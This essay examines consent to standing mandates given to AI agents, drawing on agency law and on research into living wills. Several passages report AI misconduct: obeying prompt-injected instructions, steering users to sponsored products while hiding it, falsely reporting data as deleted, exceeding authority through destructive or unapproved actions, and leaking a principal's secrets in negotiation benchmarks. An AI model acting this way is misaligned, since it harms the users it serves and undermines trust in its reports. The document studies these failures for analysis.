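| The safeguards | The company drops a rule about confirming large payments | Stop until someone other than the AI agent has approved the change |

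The model has not yet been tested empirically, and Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing the ceiling. A high ceiling gives the user little assurance, while a low one repeatedly interrupts useful work. They also leave open the problem they call compositional drift, in which several changes that are each on the approved list add up to something the user would not have approved. Parfit's account of identity raises a similar difficulty about people, who can lose their connections to an earlier self a few at a time.

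The harder problem for consent may be that the user has to write the list. She can understand the words "a new model from the same company", but possibly neither she nor the company knows how that model will choose between two insurance policies. So the information condition for valid consent is again hard to meet, this time because the unforeseen thing is the AI agent itself. A sensible list would probably preserve the agent's authority to make routine payments after almost any update, but its authority to make decisions that need judgment after very few.

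### Successors and sub-delegates

Power-of-attorney law has simpler rules for a change of attorney. Under the 2006 uniform act, an attorney's authority ends if he dies, loses capacity or resigns, and it does not pass to his heirs or business partners. If he is the principal's husband, it also ends when either of them files for divorce, unless the document provides otherwise. The principal can name a successor, who by default receives the same authority but cannot use it until every earlier attorney is unable or unwilling to serve. She can also authorize someone else to choose the successor, so a stranger might end up managing her money, but only because she agreed to delegate the choice.

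With software, by contrast, the company usually replaces the model and the mandate continues. To follow the legal rule, the mandate would have to name the replacement or specify who may choose it, for instance by accepting any later version from the same company. That resembles letting an attorney's firm choose his successor. Some people would accept this for paying the electricity bill but not for signing an insurer's documents.

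The law does not treat every change as a replacement, however. An attorney who takes up day trading, or who becomes more forgetful over two years, keeps his authority as long as he has capacity. A small update to an AI agent may be more like these changes, whereas a switch to another company's model seems more like a new attorney. Many updates will fall in between. Everyone knows when one person has replaced another, but for software the mandate has to define what counts as a replacement.

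Sub-delegation is different because the original attorney stays in place. If he has the express permission he needs and chooses and supervises the other person carefully, the uniform act protects him from liability for that person's mistakes. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) adds a rule that authority must narrow at each step in a chain of AI agents. If the woman's AI agent may spend up to $500 on repairs, it might let a second agent spend up to $150 on a plumber for one leaking tap. The second could then give a third no more authority than that.

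A successor can reasonably receive all of an attorney's authority because he takes over the whole job, while a sub-delegate needs only enough for his part. But even if the second AI agent receives only limited authority, the woman may not have agreed to its involvement. The $150 is at risk from software she did not choose, perhaps made by a company she has never heard of. If the legal rule is a good guide, she should at least have agreed that her AI agent may use others, and perhaps to which kinds. AP2 doesn't settle this, because version 0.2 doesn't cover delegation between AI agents.

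### Within every limit and still unwanted

An AI agent can satisfy every constraint and still do something the user would reject. Suppose the woman lets the agent replace her home insurance in March with a policy from either of two insurers, for no more than $900 a year. It cancels the old policy on March 3 and buys a cheaper one that starts on March 20. Both acts are within her limits, but they leave the house uninsured for seventeen days.

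Zhang and Zhang acknowledge this weakness. Their ceiling restricts what an AI agent can bring about but does not show that an act serves the user's intent. They also note that two permitted acts can combine badly, as when an AI agent reads a secret under one permission and sends a message under another. AP2's documentation similarly claims only that the constraints will limit the damage if the AI agent makes a poor choice.

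A defender could answer that the woman accepted this risk when she signed. That is a good answer about the sneakers, because the limits described nearly everything she cared about. Someone who approved up to $200 for one particular pair consented to paying $199, even if she dislikes them when they arrive. But it is a poor answer about the insurance, where the woman left out what she cared about most, having the house insured every day, because it seemed too obvious to write down.

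A better answer is that such cases should go back to her. AP2 allows this in two ways. A shop that isn't sure it can meet a request, perhaps because the user did not name a specific product, can require the user to return and confirm the purchase. And if a checker cannot tell whether a purchase satisfies a constraint, it can report an "unresolved constraint", after which the user may approve the final purchase. Both apply only when it is unclear whether a purchase meets the user's request or limits. The new insurance policy plainly meets both, so the insurer has no reason to send it back to her. Only the AI agent has information about both the cancellation and the new start date, so it would have to detect the gap and infer that she would mind.

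That brings back the judgment about her wishes that this view was supposed to make unnecessary. I think the view can allow the AI agent to use its guesses about what she wants as a reason to stop and ask, but never as a reason to exceed her limits. Zhang and Zhang's model has the same asymmetry, since authority can always shrink but cannot grow past the ceiling. If the AI agent wrongly guesses that she would object, she has to read an unnecessary message, but if it wrongly guesses that she would approve of something outside her limits, it may spend money she never agreed to spend.

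But the experiment with permission rules suggests that too many of those messages would defeat the purpose. So the answer works only if the AI agent asks rarely and about the right things.

Strict limits can also block acts the principal would want. If a pipe bursts while she is on a long flight, an attorney would call any plumber he could find, but an AI agent restricted to a list of approved companies might find them all closed. She could add a clause allowing any licensed plumber, for up to $800, if water is leaking and she hasn't answered within half an hour. With enough clauses like that, the mandate begins to resemble a general grant of authority.

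Any shop could verify that a purchase fits a mandate for "anything under $5,000", but the woman who signed it would have almost no idea what she had agreed to. AP2 does not rule out such a mandate, because constraints are optional. Defenders of this view therefore have to require limits that describe the kind of act as well as its price.

### The settlement and the beneficiary

The woman's actual mandate contains no limits of this sort, because nobody could check a settlement against words like "deal with the companies" without interpreting them. On this view, the AI agent may not accept the insurer's offer in the eighth month, although her cousin probably could if he had the same instructions and a power of attorney.

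AP2's constraints would not have helped her, because they concern purchases and the money she pays out. A settlement brings money in, so it would pass any spending limit. To cover the claims she gives up in return, the mandate would need a limit on effects, like the one in Zhang and Zhang's model. Such a limit could allow the AI agent to negotiate but not to sign a release.

She could instead have set terms for accepting an offer, such as letting the AI agent settle any claim of up to $2,000 for at least 80 percent of the latest repair estimate. With an estimate of $2,000, the insurer's offer of $1,700 meets those terms, even though the damp patch has since spread across another ceiling and the repairs may now cost far more. She could add a condition that the estimate be no more than two weeks old, but the next claim might go wrong in some other way. Since a release is final and she is easy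 to reach, it would be simpler for the agent to send her every final offer.

The view also forbids the AI agent to change her life insurance beneficiary after her divorce. The 2006 act also forbids this by default, but under the act she can expressly authorize an attorney to change beneficiaries and leave the choice of person to the attorney. Under the stated-limits view, she would have to identify the new beneficiary so that an insurer could check the limit. She might write that if a court grants her a divorce, the AI agent should replace her husband with her children in equal shares. The insurer could then compare the request with the court's decree and the children's names.

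But someone who writes that clause has foreseen the divorce and decided what should follow, so the change of beneficiary is no longer unforeseen. The stated-limits view lets consent cover unforeseen details, such as the date of a sale or the exact price of a ticket. It gives little guidance on a kind of decision the user never considered, except that she has to make it herself.

Zhang and Zhang's model would not suspend the mandate after the divorce either, because it covers changes in the AI agent and its task, not changes in the woman's life. A mandate could make such changes grounds for suspension, much as the uniform act ends a husband's authority when either spouse files for divorce. It might pause everything connected with life insurance until she has reviewed it.

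A complete pause would also be risky, because someone still has to pay the premiums. Suppose they are $40 a month, payable to an approved insurer. Over the ten months left in the mandate, the AI agent could spend $400 of her money on a policy that would pay her former husband, without exceeding any limit on its authority. She may want that for the children's sake. The AI agent should ask her and keep paying until she answers, because if the policy lapsed and she died, nobody would receive anything.

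## The view that an AI agent cannot hold such a mandate

The 2006 uniform act requires the holder of a power of attorney to be a person, which can mean a company as well as a human being, and the Restatement of Agency has the same requirement. As Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents*, the Restatement's definition of a person covers individuals, organizations with legal capacity, government bodies and "any other entity that has legal capacity to possess rights and incur obligations". Under its official comment, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, because "at present" programs are instrumentalities of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even unexpectedly, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other faulty instrument.

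The words "at present" leave room for change, as does the open-ended last category of persons, since a legislature could give programs legal capacity. Part of the original reasoning is also dated. In 2006 Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the Restatement, compared software agents to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine, but a fax machine cannot choose what to send, as an AI agent can. Legal capacity does not follow from skill, though, and a program that negotiates well still cannot own money or be sued. Agency also requires both sides to agree to the relationship, and Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that software cannot agree to anything.

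If the AI agent is only an instrument, then when it accepts the insurer's offer, the woman in the running example has accepted it herself. That may settle whether she is bound, but it doesn't show that she consented, because neither she nor anyone who owes her loyalty has considered the offer.

### Several companies and one user

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that the analogy with an attorney fails partly because too many parties control the software. One company trains the model, another may run it on its servers, and a developer connects it to tools and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally don't see. The user who types a request can't inspect or change most of what shapes the result, and she has no contract with most of the companies involved.

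Outsiders can also influence an AI agent through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. The agent may follow them as if they came from its user. An insurer could try to bribe or persuade a human attorney, but it couldn't redirect him by hiding an instruction in an attachment.

Most of the evidence on loyalty shows what companies can make models do. Cheong and colleagues cite a test by Addison Wu and colleagues of 23 language models that recommended products to users. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship, and some system prompts got them to promote payday loans. They did this through omissions and slanted framing rather than outright lies. The models were following a company's instructions, so the result is stronger evidence of divided control than of any tendency of software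 to cheat, but the user would be misled either way. If an AI agent picked the home insurer that paid its maker a commission, and the premium was under her limit, she would probably never find out.

Desai and Riedl point out that OpenAI put such an order of priority in writing in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The company's instructions came first, the developer's second and the user's third. In one example, a store's assistant declined to help a customer buy a competitor's product. Desai and Riedl conclude that such an assistant would, in the legal sense, be the store's agent, not the customer's. OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, but still within boundaries the company sets.

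The other three duties that Cheong and colleagues examine are disclosure, care and obedience. The evidence on these concerns competence more than conflicts of interest. Many of the examples come from a 2026 study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues. One AI agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from its memory file, but they were still in the text of the current session. Another reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. In another case, AI agents handed over 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than their owner called the request urgent.

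Desai and Riedl are less alarmed by the same study. They stress that malicious users initiated all the malicious behavior, often with substantial effort, and sometimes failed. That is reassuring about an AI agent that pays the water bill, but less so about one that bargains with an insurer, because the insurer has a financial reason to make that effort.

Courts also lack a standard of care for software. They judge an attorney by what a reasonable attorney would have done, relying on licensing rules, professional codes and earlier cases. Benchmarks for AI agents rank models, but a court can't use them to determine which mistakes a careful AI agent might still make. Reliability is a separate problem. Cheong and colleagues cite an evaluation of 14 leading AI agents, which found that over 18 months, consistency from one run to the next had not improved as much as accuracy.

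The objection that AI agents forget instructions and make mistakes is likely to weaken as models improve. Human attorneys also do both, and Cheong and colleagues accept that the failures they document may look different in a year. A more capable model would not solve the problem of divided control, though, and might even follow the company's hidden instructions more skillfully.

### Nothing to lose

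An attorney who steals from his principal can lose his savings, his reputation and sometimes his freedom. Cheong and colleagues argue that fiduciary duties work largely because people fear such losses, and an AI agent has nothing comparable at stake. Kolt similarly argues that companies give executives shares so that they profit when the owners do, but a program has no use for shares. Someone could design it to care about its own money, but as the philosopher Matthew Oliver observes, that would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

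Kolt adds that incentives may address the wrong problem. The usual worry with human agents is their motives, but an AI agent often fails because it lacks the competence for an unfamiliar task. Penalties would not teach it to recognize, for example, that a damp ceiling makes a settlement unwise.

He also doubts that monitoring and enforcement would work, because AI agents can act very fast, in huge numbers, and for reasons nobody can interpret. People who supervise software built to outperform them may not be able to judge its work. Desai and Riedl reply that software can be easier to supervise than a person, since a developer can program it to report what it does and a bank can send an alert for every large payment. Each view seems right about different decisions. The woman would learn from an alert that $1,700 had arrived from her insurer, but not whether she should have held out for more.

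The difficulty is greatest when the instructions leave the most open. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying what to sell, to whom, or how. A human agent would also have to fill those gaps, but would have a legally enforceable duty to do so loyally.

### Seventeen models with a mandate

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested AI negotiators in situations close to the woman's insurance claim. The test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, contains 1,764 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills, insurance and second-hand sales. In each, a model receives a mandate with two thresholds. It may accept a good enough offer without asking, must never accept one below the principal's limit, and must ask before accepting anything in between. It also knows private facts about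 the principal and needs permission to share some documents.

The model can consult a simulated principal at any point, but doing so uses one turn. In 30 percent of the situations, the principal tightens the limit partway through. Fixed rules determine the other side's offers, so the loss from a disclosure can be measured. If the model reveals the principal's limit, the other side offers exactly that amount and goes no higher.

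Liu tested 17 downloadable, open-weight models on 1,435 of these negotiations. A model achieved a "faithful success" if it reached the right outcome, which was sometimes to walk away, without any breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality.

| Result | Best model overall | Range across the 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful success | 75% | 6–75% |
| Made an agreement or shared a document without the required approval | 10% | 2–23% |
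| Accepted terms below the principal's limit | 1% | 1–26% |
| Told the other side the principal's limit | 2% | 2–80% |
| Revealed a sensitive fact | 7% | 3–33% |
| Obeyed a planted instruction, when there was one | 25% | 5–57% |

Most models respected the limit more often than they kept it secret. In one negotiation, the best model overall told an internet provider that its client would complain to the state unless she got at least $145. The provider had offered $140, and the deal closed at $145. Across all models, 48 percent of agreements involved at least one breach, compared with 18 percent for the best model. When principals had tightened the mandate and said so, 13 percent of later agreements satisfied only the old limit.

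Liu's figures probably understate what the strongest AI agents can do, because the test included none of the leading commercial systems and ran its models with reasoning off or low. The simulated opponents also exploit disclosures more ruthlessly than most real opponents would.

A simple program that followed fixed rules achieved faithful success in 92 percent of the negotiations, a higher rate than any of the models. Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built, which gave it an advantage. Still, its results show that software can keep to a mandate and protect a secret without understanding loyalty. That weakens the claim that AI agents can't behave as the duties require, but it doesn't show that they can owe those duties, since a principal whose secret got out would have no claim against the program.

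### Legal status or better software

The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White argued the opposite in their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. They thought the law should treat programs as the agents of the people who use them. This could protect users, because a principal is generally not bound by acts outside the authority she gave or appeared to give. If a program is only an instrument, it has no authority to exceed, so its user bears the losses from its errors. Chopra and White also thought that once programs "wield significant amounts of executive power", nobody would gain anything by denying them legal personality.

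Desai and Riedl fear that companies would benefit greatly if AI agents were granted legal personhood. An Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and the airline refused to honor it. Before a Canadian tribunal in 2024, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument. If it had succeeded, the customer could have sought compensation only from the chatbot, which had no money.

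That is a good objection to legal personality, but it is weaker against Chopra and White's more modest idea that a user should be bound only by acts within the authority she gave. Courts could adopt that rule without giving programs any assets or rights. It would help the woman escape an unauthorized settlement, but it wouldn't ensure that the agent acted in her interests when making an authorized one.

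Desai and Riedl prefer to use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Part of their solution already exists, because AI agents act on other systems largely through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send another requests in a set format that the receiving program can reject. In their example, a historian named Marla asks an AI agent to acquire references on an obscure theory but forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a book that competing pricing algorithms have driven up to $24 million, as happened on Amazon in 2011. Her card company declines the payment, and the mistake has no further consequences.

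Desai and Riedl also want developers to add loyalty and disclosure to the usual aims of training, which are to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Suppose a user will pay up to $450 for a phonograph, and an AI agent buys one for $350 because the seller pays the agent's maker a commission, even though the same model was available elsewhere for $300. The agent has followed every instruction and been helpful, but it has not been loyal. Finally, they suggest that AI agents explain how they understand a task before doing anything irreversible, so that the user can correct them.

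Outside checks work well against absurd purchases but, like spending limits, would not catch a bad settlement. Liu's results suggest a similar division. On one model, code that blocked unauthorized steps removed nearly all the unauthorized agreements but did nothing to stop the model from revealing secrets. Requiring the agent to explain before acting is more promising for the woman's claim. If it told her, "I am about to give up any claim for later damage," she could mention the second ceiling. But the explanation has to be accurate, and Cheong and colleagues cite research showing that a model's stated reasons can omit what determined its answer. A plain description of the act and its consequences would be safer to rely on than the model's account of why it chose the act.

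Even excellent software will sometimes fail, and the user then needs someone who must answer for the failure. Desai and Riedl agree that the companies behind the software should be responsible.

### The company as attorney

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) answers the objection that a tool cannot owe anyone loyalty by arguing that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy it. Under a standing mandate, the company would then be the attorney and the AI agent its instrument. A company can accept an appointment, own assets and lose a lawsuit, so the proposal answers the objections about both legal capacity and deterrence.

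Cheong and colleagues are skeptical of one route to this result, the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit on the job. Courts ask whether the employee was acting within the scope of employment, and often whether he was pursuing his own purposes. Those questions make little sense for software. But if the company itself were the attorney, it would owe its duties directly, so nobody would need to compare the AI agent to an employee. There is precedent for putting duties on firms in the United States, where the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 imposes fiduciary and disclosure requirements on advisory firms.

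Several companies may have contributed to the same bad decision, and the woman can't be expected to work out which one caused it. The simplest arrangement would be to make the company she signed up with liable to her and let it recover what it can from the others. Cheong and colleagues propose records of which party shaped which behavior, and rules that shift the burden of proof to defendants who control the evidence.

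Conflicts of interest are harder to resolve. The same company might supply AI agents to the woman and to her insurer. A human attorney acting for both sides of a settlement would need informed consent from both. A company might also refuse to act as anyone's attorney. Software terms commonly don't guarantee that the product will work perfectly, and accepting a duty of loyalty would expose the company to claims far larger than a subscription fee. It might accept that duty for paying bills but not for settling claims, which would at least show customers which decisions it was willing to take responsibility for.

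### What she can still agree to

People can consent to decisions made by things that have no duties to them. The woman could let a coin toss choose between two broadband contracts, or leave a standing order to sell her shares if the price falls below $50. Nobody would say her consent was void because a coin has no duty of loyalty, so the lack of a fiduciary doesn't defeat consent by itself. Whether she has consented depends largely on what she thought she was agreeing to.

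Cheong and colleagues worry that the word "agent", and much of the related marketing, leads users to expect someone who represents their interests. They want companies to state plainly that the product is not a fiduciary and owes no duty of loyalty. This disclosure matters for consent. If the woman believed that the AI agent worked only for her, while its maker took commissions from insurers, she lacked a fact that could well have changed her decision. Her consent to the agent's choice of insurer would be doubtful even if the premium was within her limit.

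A clear warning would fix that problem but leave another. According to the Restatement's comments, which Kolt quotes, the duty of loyalty spares a principal from listing every qualification. Without it, she would need to define authority "in more elaborate and specific form". That helps explain why "deal with the companies" could cover a settlement when her cousin held the mandate. If nobody has that duty, reading the same words as permission to give up a claim is much less reasonable.

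I think the objection therefore rules out a broad reading of her consent but does not invalidate it. She has agreed to have her electricity bill paid, since that depends very little on anyone's loyalty, but not to let the software settle her claim on whatever terms it selects. If a company accepted an attorney's duties, her general wording could reasonably cover more, although damages from the company would not reopen the claim against her insurer. Even then, the company would need her express permission to change the life insurance beneficiary, as her cousin would.

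The missing duties matter most after her stroke. While she is well, she can make up for some of them by reading her statements and asking why the AI agent chose a particular insurer. Once she can't, an AI agent with no accountable company behind it may spend her money with nobody checking for her. It should still pay the mortgage that month, but somebody who can owe her loyalty needs to take over the decisions that require judgment.

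## Can people settle later decisions in advance?

After her stroke, the woman in the running example needs somebody to make her decisions, unless she has already made them herself. Anyone who relies on her earlier choices or stated limits assumes that she could decide in advance for situations she had not yet faced. Doctors have tested that assumption on living wills for decades, and researchers have started to test it on people who use AI agents.

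### What the author of a directive has to know

Medical ethics requires informed consent even for a flu shot. *Enough* (Fagerlin and Schneider, 2004) points out that people sign living wills, which may determine whether they live or die, while knowing far less than that standard requires. Even in Oregon, after two referendums on assisted suicide, only 46 percent of people knew that patients may legally stop life-sustaining treatment. Those who had experienced illness or had already written a directive did not know significantly more.

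A leaflet could correct that mistake about the law, but a healthy person still wouldn't know what illness will be like for her. Fagerlin and Schneider quote the writer Wilfrid Sheed, who had both polio and cancer: "you'd be amazed at how little you're willing to settle for." *The Limits of Advance Directives in Maintaining Autonomy* (Kollisch, Santulli and Bernat, 2021) reports a similar argument that older people are often content with a quality of life they used to regard as intolerable.

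If a directive required firsthand knowledge of the condition it covers, no directive about severe dementia could bind, because nobody recovers from severe dementia and then writes one. A defender of directives can reply that this requirement is too strict, since a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if she doesn't want to hear the details. Dworkin's defense of precedent autonomy doesn't require a good forecast either.

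How much someone needs to know when writing an advance directive seems to depend on the reason for the instruction. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood doesn't need to know what bleeding feels like, because his objection doesn't depend on how he will feel. But a woman who refuses in advance to be treated if she has dementia, because she expects to be miserable, is relying on a prediction. If she turns out to be cheerful, the prediction was wrong, and it is much less clear that anyone should follow her instruction.

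Even someone with firm convictions has to know which cases her words cover. *Advance Care Planning (ACP) vs. Advance Serious Illness Preparations and Planning (ASIPP)* describes a fit older woman who declared, "I would never want to be on machines." When her visitor asked whether she would accept them temporarily if she would probably recover, her determined look changed to something close to panic. She had meant what she said, but she had apparently never considered using a ventilator for a week and then coming off it.

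The Dartmouth Dementia Directive, which Kollisch and colleagues describe, addresses some of this uncertainty by letting people state their wishes separately for each stage of dementia. They can also choose whether others should follow the directive despite their later objections, or whether a proxy should consider those wishes but decide based on the circumstances at the time. People who doubt their ability to predict what they will want can choose the second option.

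Instructions about money also differ in how much they depend on predicting the future. A woman can ask for her disabled brother's rent to be paid whatever happens to her without knowing much about the future. But if she tells an AI agent to accept any settlement worth 80 percent of the repair estimate, she is predicting that the estimate will include most of the damage.

### Five things a living will needs

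Fagerlin and Schneider accept for the sake of argument that living wills would serve autonomy if they worked. They then list five conditions for living wills to work and argue that people meet none of them reliably.

| Condition | Some of the evidence they cite |
|---|---|
| People write living wills | About 18 percent of Americans had one; all the dialysis patients in one study thought it a good idea, but only 35 percent had done it |
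| They know what they will want | 77 percent of 201 older people changed their minds at least once when researchers described the same treatment differently |
| They state it clearly | When Schneider asked people what their living wills said, the usual answer was "It says I don't want to be a vegetable" |
| The document reaches the people deciding | Researchers found the form in the charts of only 16 percent of 182 hospital patients who had completed one |
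| Those people understand and follow it | A quarter of the patients in one study received care inconsistent with their living wills |

Software should do better than hospitals on at least one of these conditions, because an AI agent has its instructions at hand, whereas a living will may be in a lawyer's filing cabinet during an emergency. But the user still has to know what she will want and put it into words, and the software may make that harder. In the study of 201 older people, 12 percent chose a treatment when it was described negatively, 18 percent when it was described in the wording of an existing directive, and 30 percent when it was described positively. A company that writes the setup screen for an AI agent has similar influence over the rules its users choose.

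Better drafting of living-will forms has not solved the problem. Early forms stated general wishes that could mean almost anything. Later ones asked detailed questions about particular treatments, which required patients to decide more than they could understand. Drafters then tried the "values history", a long account of the patient's beliefs from which others could infer answers. Fagerlin and Schneider think such documents mostly produce platitudes, and they quote Justice Holmes: "General propositions do not decide concrete cases." The woman's instruction to "keep costs down" is too vague in the same way as the early forms, while an instruction to settle at 80 percent would, like the detailed forms, require her to decide more than she could understand.

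Wills that leave property to heirs work better. Most people have little to leave and few plausible heirs, and lawyers have spent centuries developing standard phrases that courts know how to read. If someone doesn't use the right words, the court applies a default rule. Much of household finance is similarly narrow. An instruction to pay the water company up to $60 a month leaves little to interpret, but an instruction about when to accept a settlement, like one about when to accept a ventilator, leaves more.

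Some people would also rather not decide. In SUPPORT and HELP, two large studies of hospital patients, 78.0 and 70.8 percent respectively preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor instead of having their own preferences followed. Fagerlin and Schneider suggest that many patients care more about who makes the decision than about which decision is made.

They conclude that governments and hospitals should stop promoting living wills, but they do not object to durable powers of attorney. They would still recommend a living will to a patient whose condition is plain, whose crisis is close and whose wishes are specific and strong. That exception is important for mandates because a user who signs a one-hour mandate to buy one pair of shoes is in much the same position. Their broader claim, that no improvement could make living wills work as a policy, goes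 beyond their evidence. Some of that evidence concerns missing forms, a problem a hospital can fix even if it costs a lot.

### When hospitals tried harder

SUPPORT also tested whether more effort would help. Its second phase enrolled about 4,800 seriously ill patients at five American teaching hospitals. In the intervention group, doctors received estimates of how their patients were likely to fare, and specially trained nurses talked with patients and families about their wishes and passed on what they learned. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, 1995) reported that the program did not improve care or patient outcomes, or reduce the use of hospital resources. The adjusted ratio of resource use between the two groups was 1.05, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.12.

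*Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* considers many explanations for the program's failure. Doctors may have found the nurses too easy to ignore, the program may have started too late with each patient, or ordinary care may not have been seriously flawed. The most radical explanation is that the researchers were wrong to think they could improve the experience of dying patients by improving individual decisions. Because the trial changed so many things at once, it cannot show which explanation is right, and the program's failure is not direct evidence that patients' instructions were bad.

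The physician Joan Teno and her colleagues studied why directives had so little effect. According to Fagerlin and Schneider, the team saw no sign that any doctor had simply decided to ignore one. The directives were vague, and relatives were often absent or too distressed to insist on them. Doctors and families also did not think a directive applied until the patient seemed "absolutely, hopelessly ill", and by then treatment looked pointless anyway. That point can be very hard to recognize. A typical heart-failure patient who will die tomorrow still has, by doctors' estimates, an even chance of surviving six more months.

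An instruction for the future therefore needs a trigger that someone can detect in time. A divorce decree is a good trigger because it has a date. Loss of capacity is a poor one for an AI agent. Even if the woman had written the right instruction for the months after her stroke, the agent might never have applied it.

### How often people change their minds

Fagerlin and Schneider cite a study of eighteen women in a natural-childbirth class. Before labor, the women's preferences about anesthesia were fairly stable. In active labor they moved toward avoiding pain, and after the birth they moved back toward avoiding anesthesia next time. A woman who had written "no anesthesia" in advance would have correctly stated her wishes before and after labor, but not during it. Eighteen women are very few, but a larger study would not settle which of these preferences should count.

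In a meta-analysis of eleven studies, the stability of preferences about life-sustaining treatment was 71 percent, with individual studies ranging from 57 to 89 percent. Reviewers have since disagreed about how to interpret such results. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, say that earlier reviews supported the assumption of stability because they relied on studies that questioned patients only twice, a short time apart. They include *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) among these reviews.

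Murali and colleagues reviewed 25 newer studies of 5,711 seriously ill patients. Researchers asked about treatments such as resuscitation, where patients wanted to die, or broader goals such as living longer or having less pain. In 10 of the 25 studies, at least half the patients changed their answer. Broad goals were no more stable than specific preferences, which weakens the case for recording values instead of detailed instructions. Changes in health, mood and understanding of the prognosis seemed to drive many of the shifts. Talking about future care between assessments did not clearly make preferences more stable.

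The figures need careful reading, because Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if her answer changed even once. Among the 15 studies they rated as good, each additional assessment went with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of unstable patients. Some increase is what one would expect from the measure itself. Suppose each patient independently has a 20 percent chance of changing her answer between one assessment and the next. After two assessments, 20 percent of patients would count as unstable. After seven assessments, the share would be

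1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74 percent,

although nobody had become any more changeable. Many of those patients might also have returned to their first answer. In one study that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, the desire for life-sustaining treatment fell after a stay in the hospital and had nearly recovered three to six months later.

Some of the studies had the opposite fault, because they counted patients who dropped out as stable. But the relevant measure for consent is how often a recorded wish differs from what the patient wants on the day someone acts on it. The 71 percent figure is closer to that measure than a count of every change is, and it still means an instruction could be out of date nearly a third of the time.

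### The dispute over advance care planning

Advance care planning is broader than writing a living will. It includes discussing one's values, recording one's wishes and choosing a proxy. In *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021), three prominent American specialists in palliative care, wrote that its logic was appealing but that it did not improve care at the end of life.

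They relied partly on a 2018 overview of 80 systematic reviews, which found no evidence that planning made care more likely to match patients' goals. They also cited five later randomized trials with a total of 15,152 participants. The trials enrolled cancer patients, nursing-home residents, older people in primary care, adults with serious illnesses and patients with heart failure. None found that planning, compared with usual care, meaningfully changed patients' quality of life, their use of health care, or how well their care matched their goals.

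Morrison and colleagues list eight steps that must all go right. Patients must be able to say what they would want in hypothetical situations, clinicians must draw out these wishes, and someone must write them down. The wishes must not have changed by the time patients lose capacity, and a directive or proxy must be available. The proxy must follow the patient's wishes when deciding, clinicians must read and honor the documents, and the health system must pay for the care. If each step had an independent 90 percent chance of success, all eight would succeed only about 43 percent of the time. Morrison and colleagues would rather people appointed a proxy and clinicians improved the conversations held when a real decision is due.

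Supporters can point to large observational studies. *Attitudes towards advance care planning amongst community-based older people in England* cites a review of 113 studies, in which people who planned tended to receive fewer aggressive treatments and more hospice care. It also cites British research on more than 20,000 survey responses from bereaved people, which linked planning with less time in the hospital near death. But people who plan may already differ from people who don't. Someone who wants to die at home has a reason both to write a plan and to avoid the hospital, so the plan may not have kept her out. The randomized trials therefore deserve more weight.

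The newest trials have not ended the dispute. *Advance Care Planning, End-of-Life Preferences, and Burdensome Care* (2025) reports the SHARING Choices trial. In it, 19 primary-care practices offered planning to 22,949 patients aged 65 or over, while 32 practices gave usual care to 41,966. Among patients with no wishes on record, 12.0 percent in the planning group recorded some within a year, compared with 6.6 percent in the usual-care group. But among 1,498 seriously ill patients who died, 28.8 percent in the planning group received potentially burdensome care in their last six months, compared with 20.9 percent in the usual-care group.

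That result is surprising, but patients may have wanted care that was counted as "potentially burdensome." The measure did not compare treatment with each patient's wishes, so the result doesn't show that planning led doctors to override patients. Only 1,181 people in the planning group had a conversation with a trained facilitator, so the trial mainly tested the effect of offering help with planning.

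A smaller trial had more encouraging results. In *Effect of Emergency Department-Initiated Video-Enhanced Advance Care Planning on Documentation* (2026), Volandes, Bohossian and colleagues randomly assigned 598 patients in three emergency departments to usual care or to a video, a conversation and an alert to their doctors. After three months, 45.6 percent of the intervention group had a plan on record, compared with 31.3 percent of the usual-care group. Among the 94 patients who died, care also matched goals better in the intervention group, with a median score of 10 out of 10, compared with 7 for usual care. This was a secondary outcome in a small group, so the finding needs to be replicated. NIH Collaboratory's *Video Decision Aid and Clinician Communication Training Boost Advance Care Planning* (2025) describes a trial in cancer clinics where a video and clinician training also increased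 the number of recorded plans.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement. *Reimagining and rebranding advance care planning* cites a review that found care matched patients' wishes better only in studies of patients who were about to die. Those patients know their illness and can see which decisions are coming, unlike someone filling out a form at a routine checkup. The trials show fairly clearly that hospitals can get more people to write down their wishes. There is much weaker evidence that those people then get what they want, and the best of it comes from people who wrote down their wishes shortly before the decision.

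### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

People can also write rules for an AI agent shortly before it acts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026), Ting Yan tested how well such rules protect people. The analysis included 113 adults in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary AI agent through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterward.

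The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, such as booking a $35 airport ride. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls overreach:

- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 of travel insurance
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was traveling
- buying a $25 lounge pass
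- reading private messages

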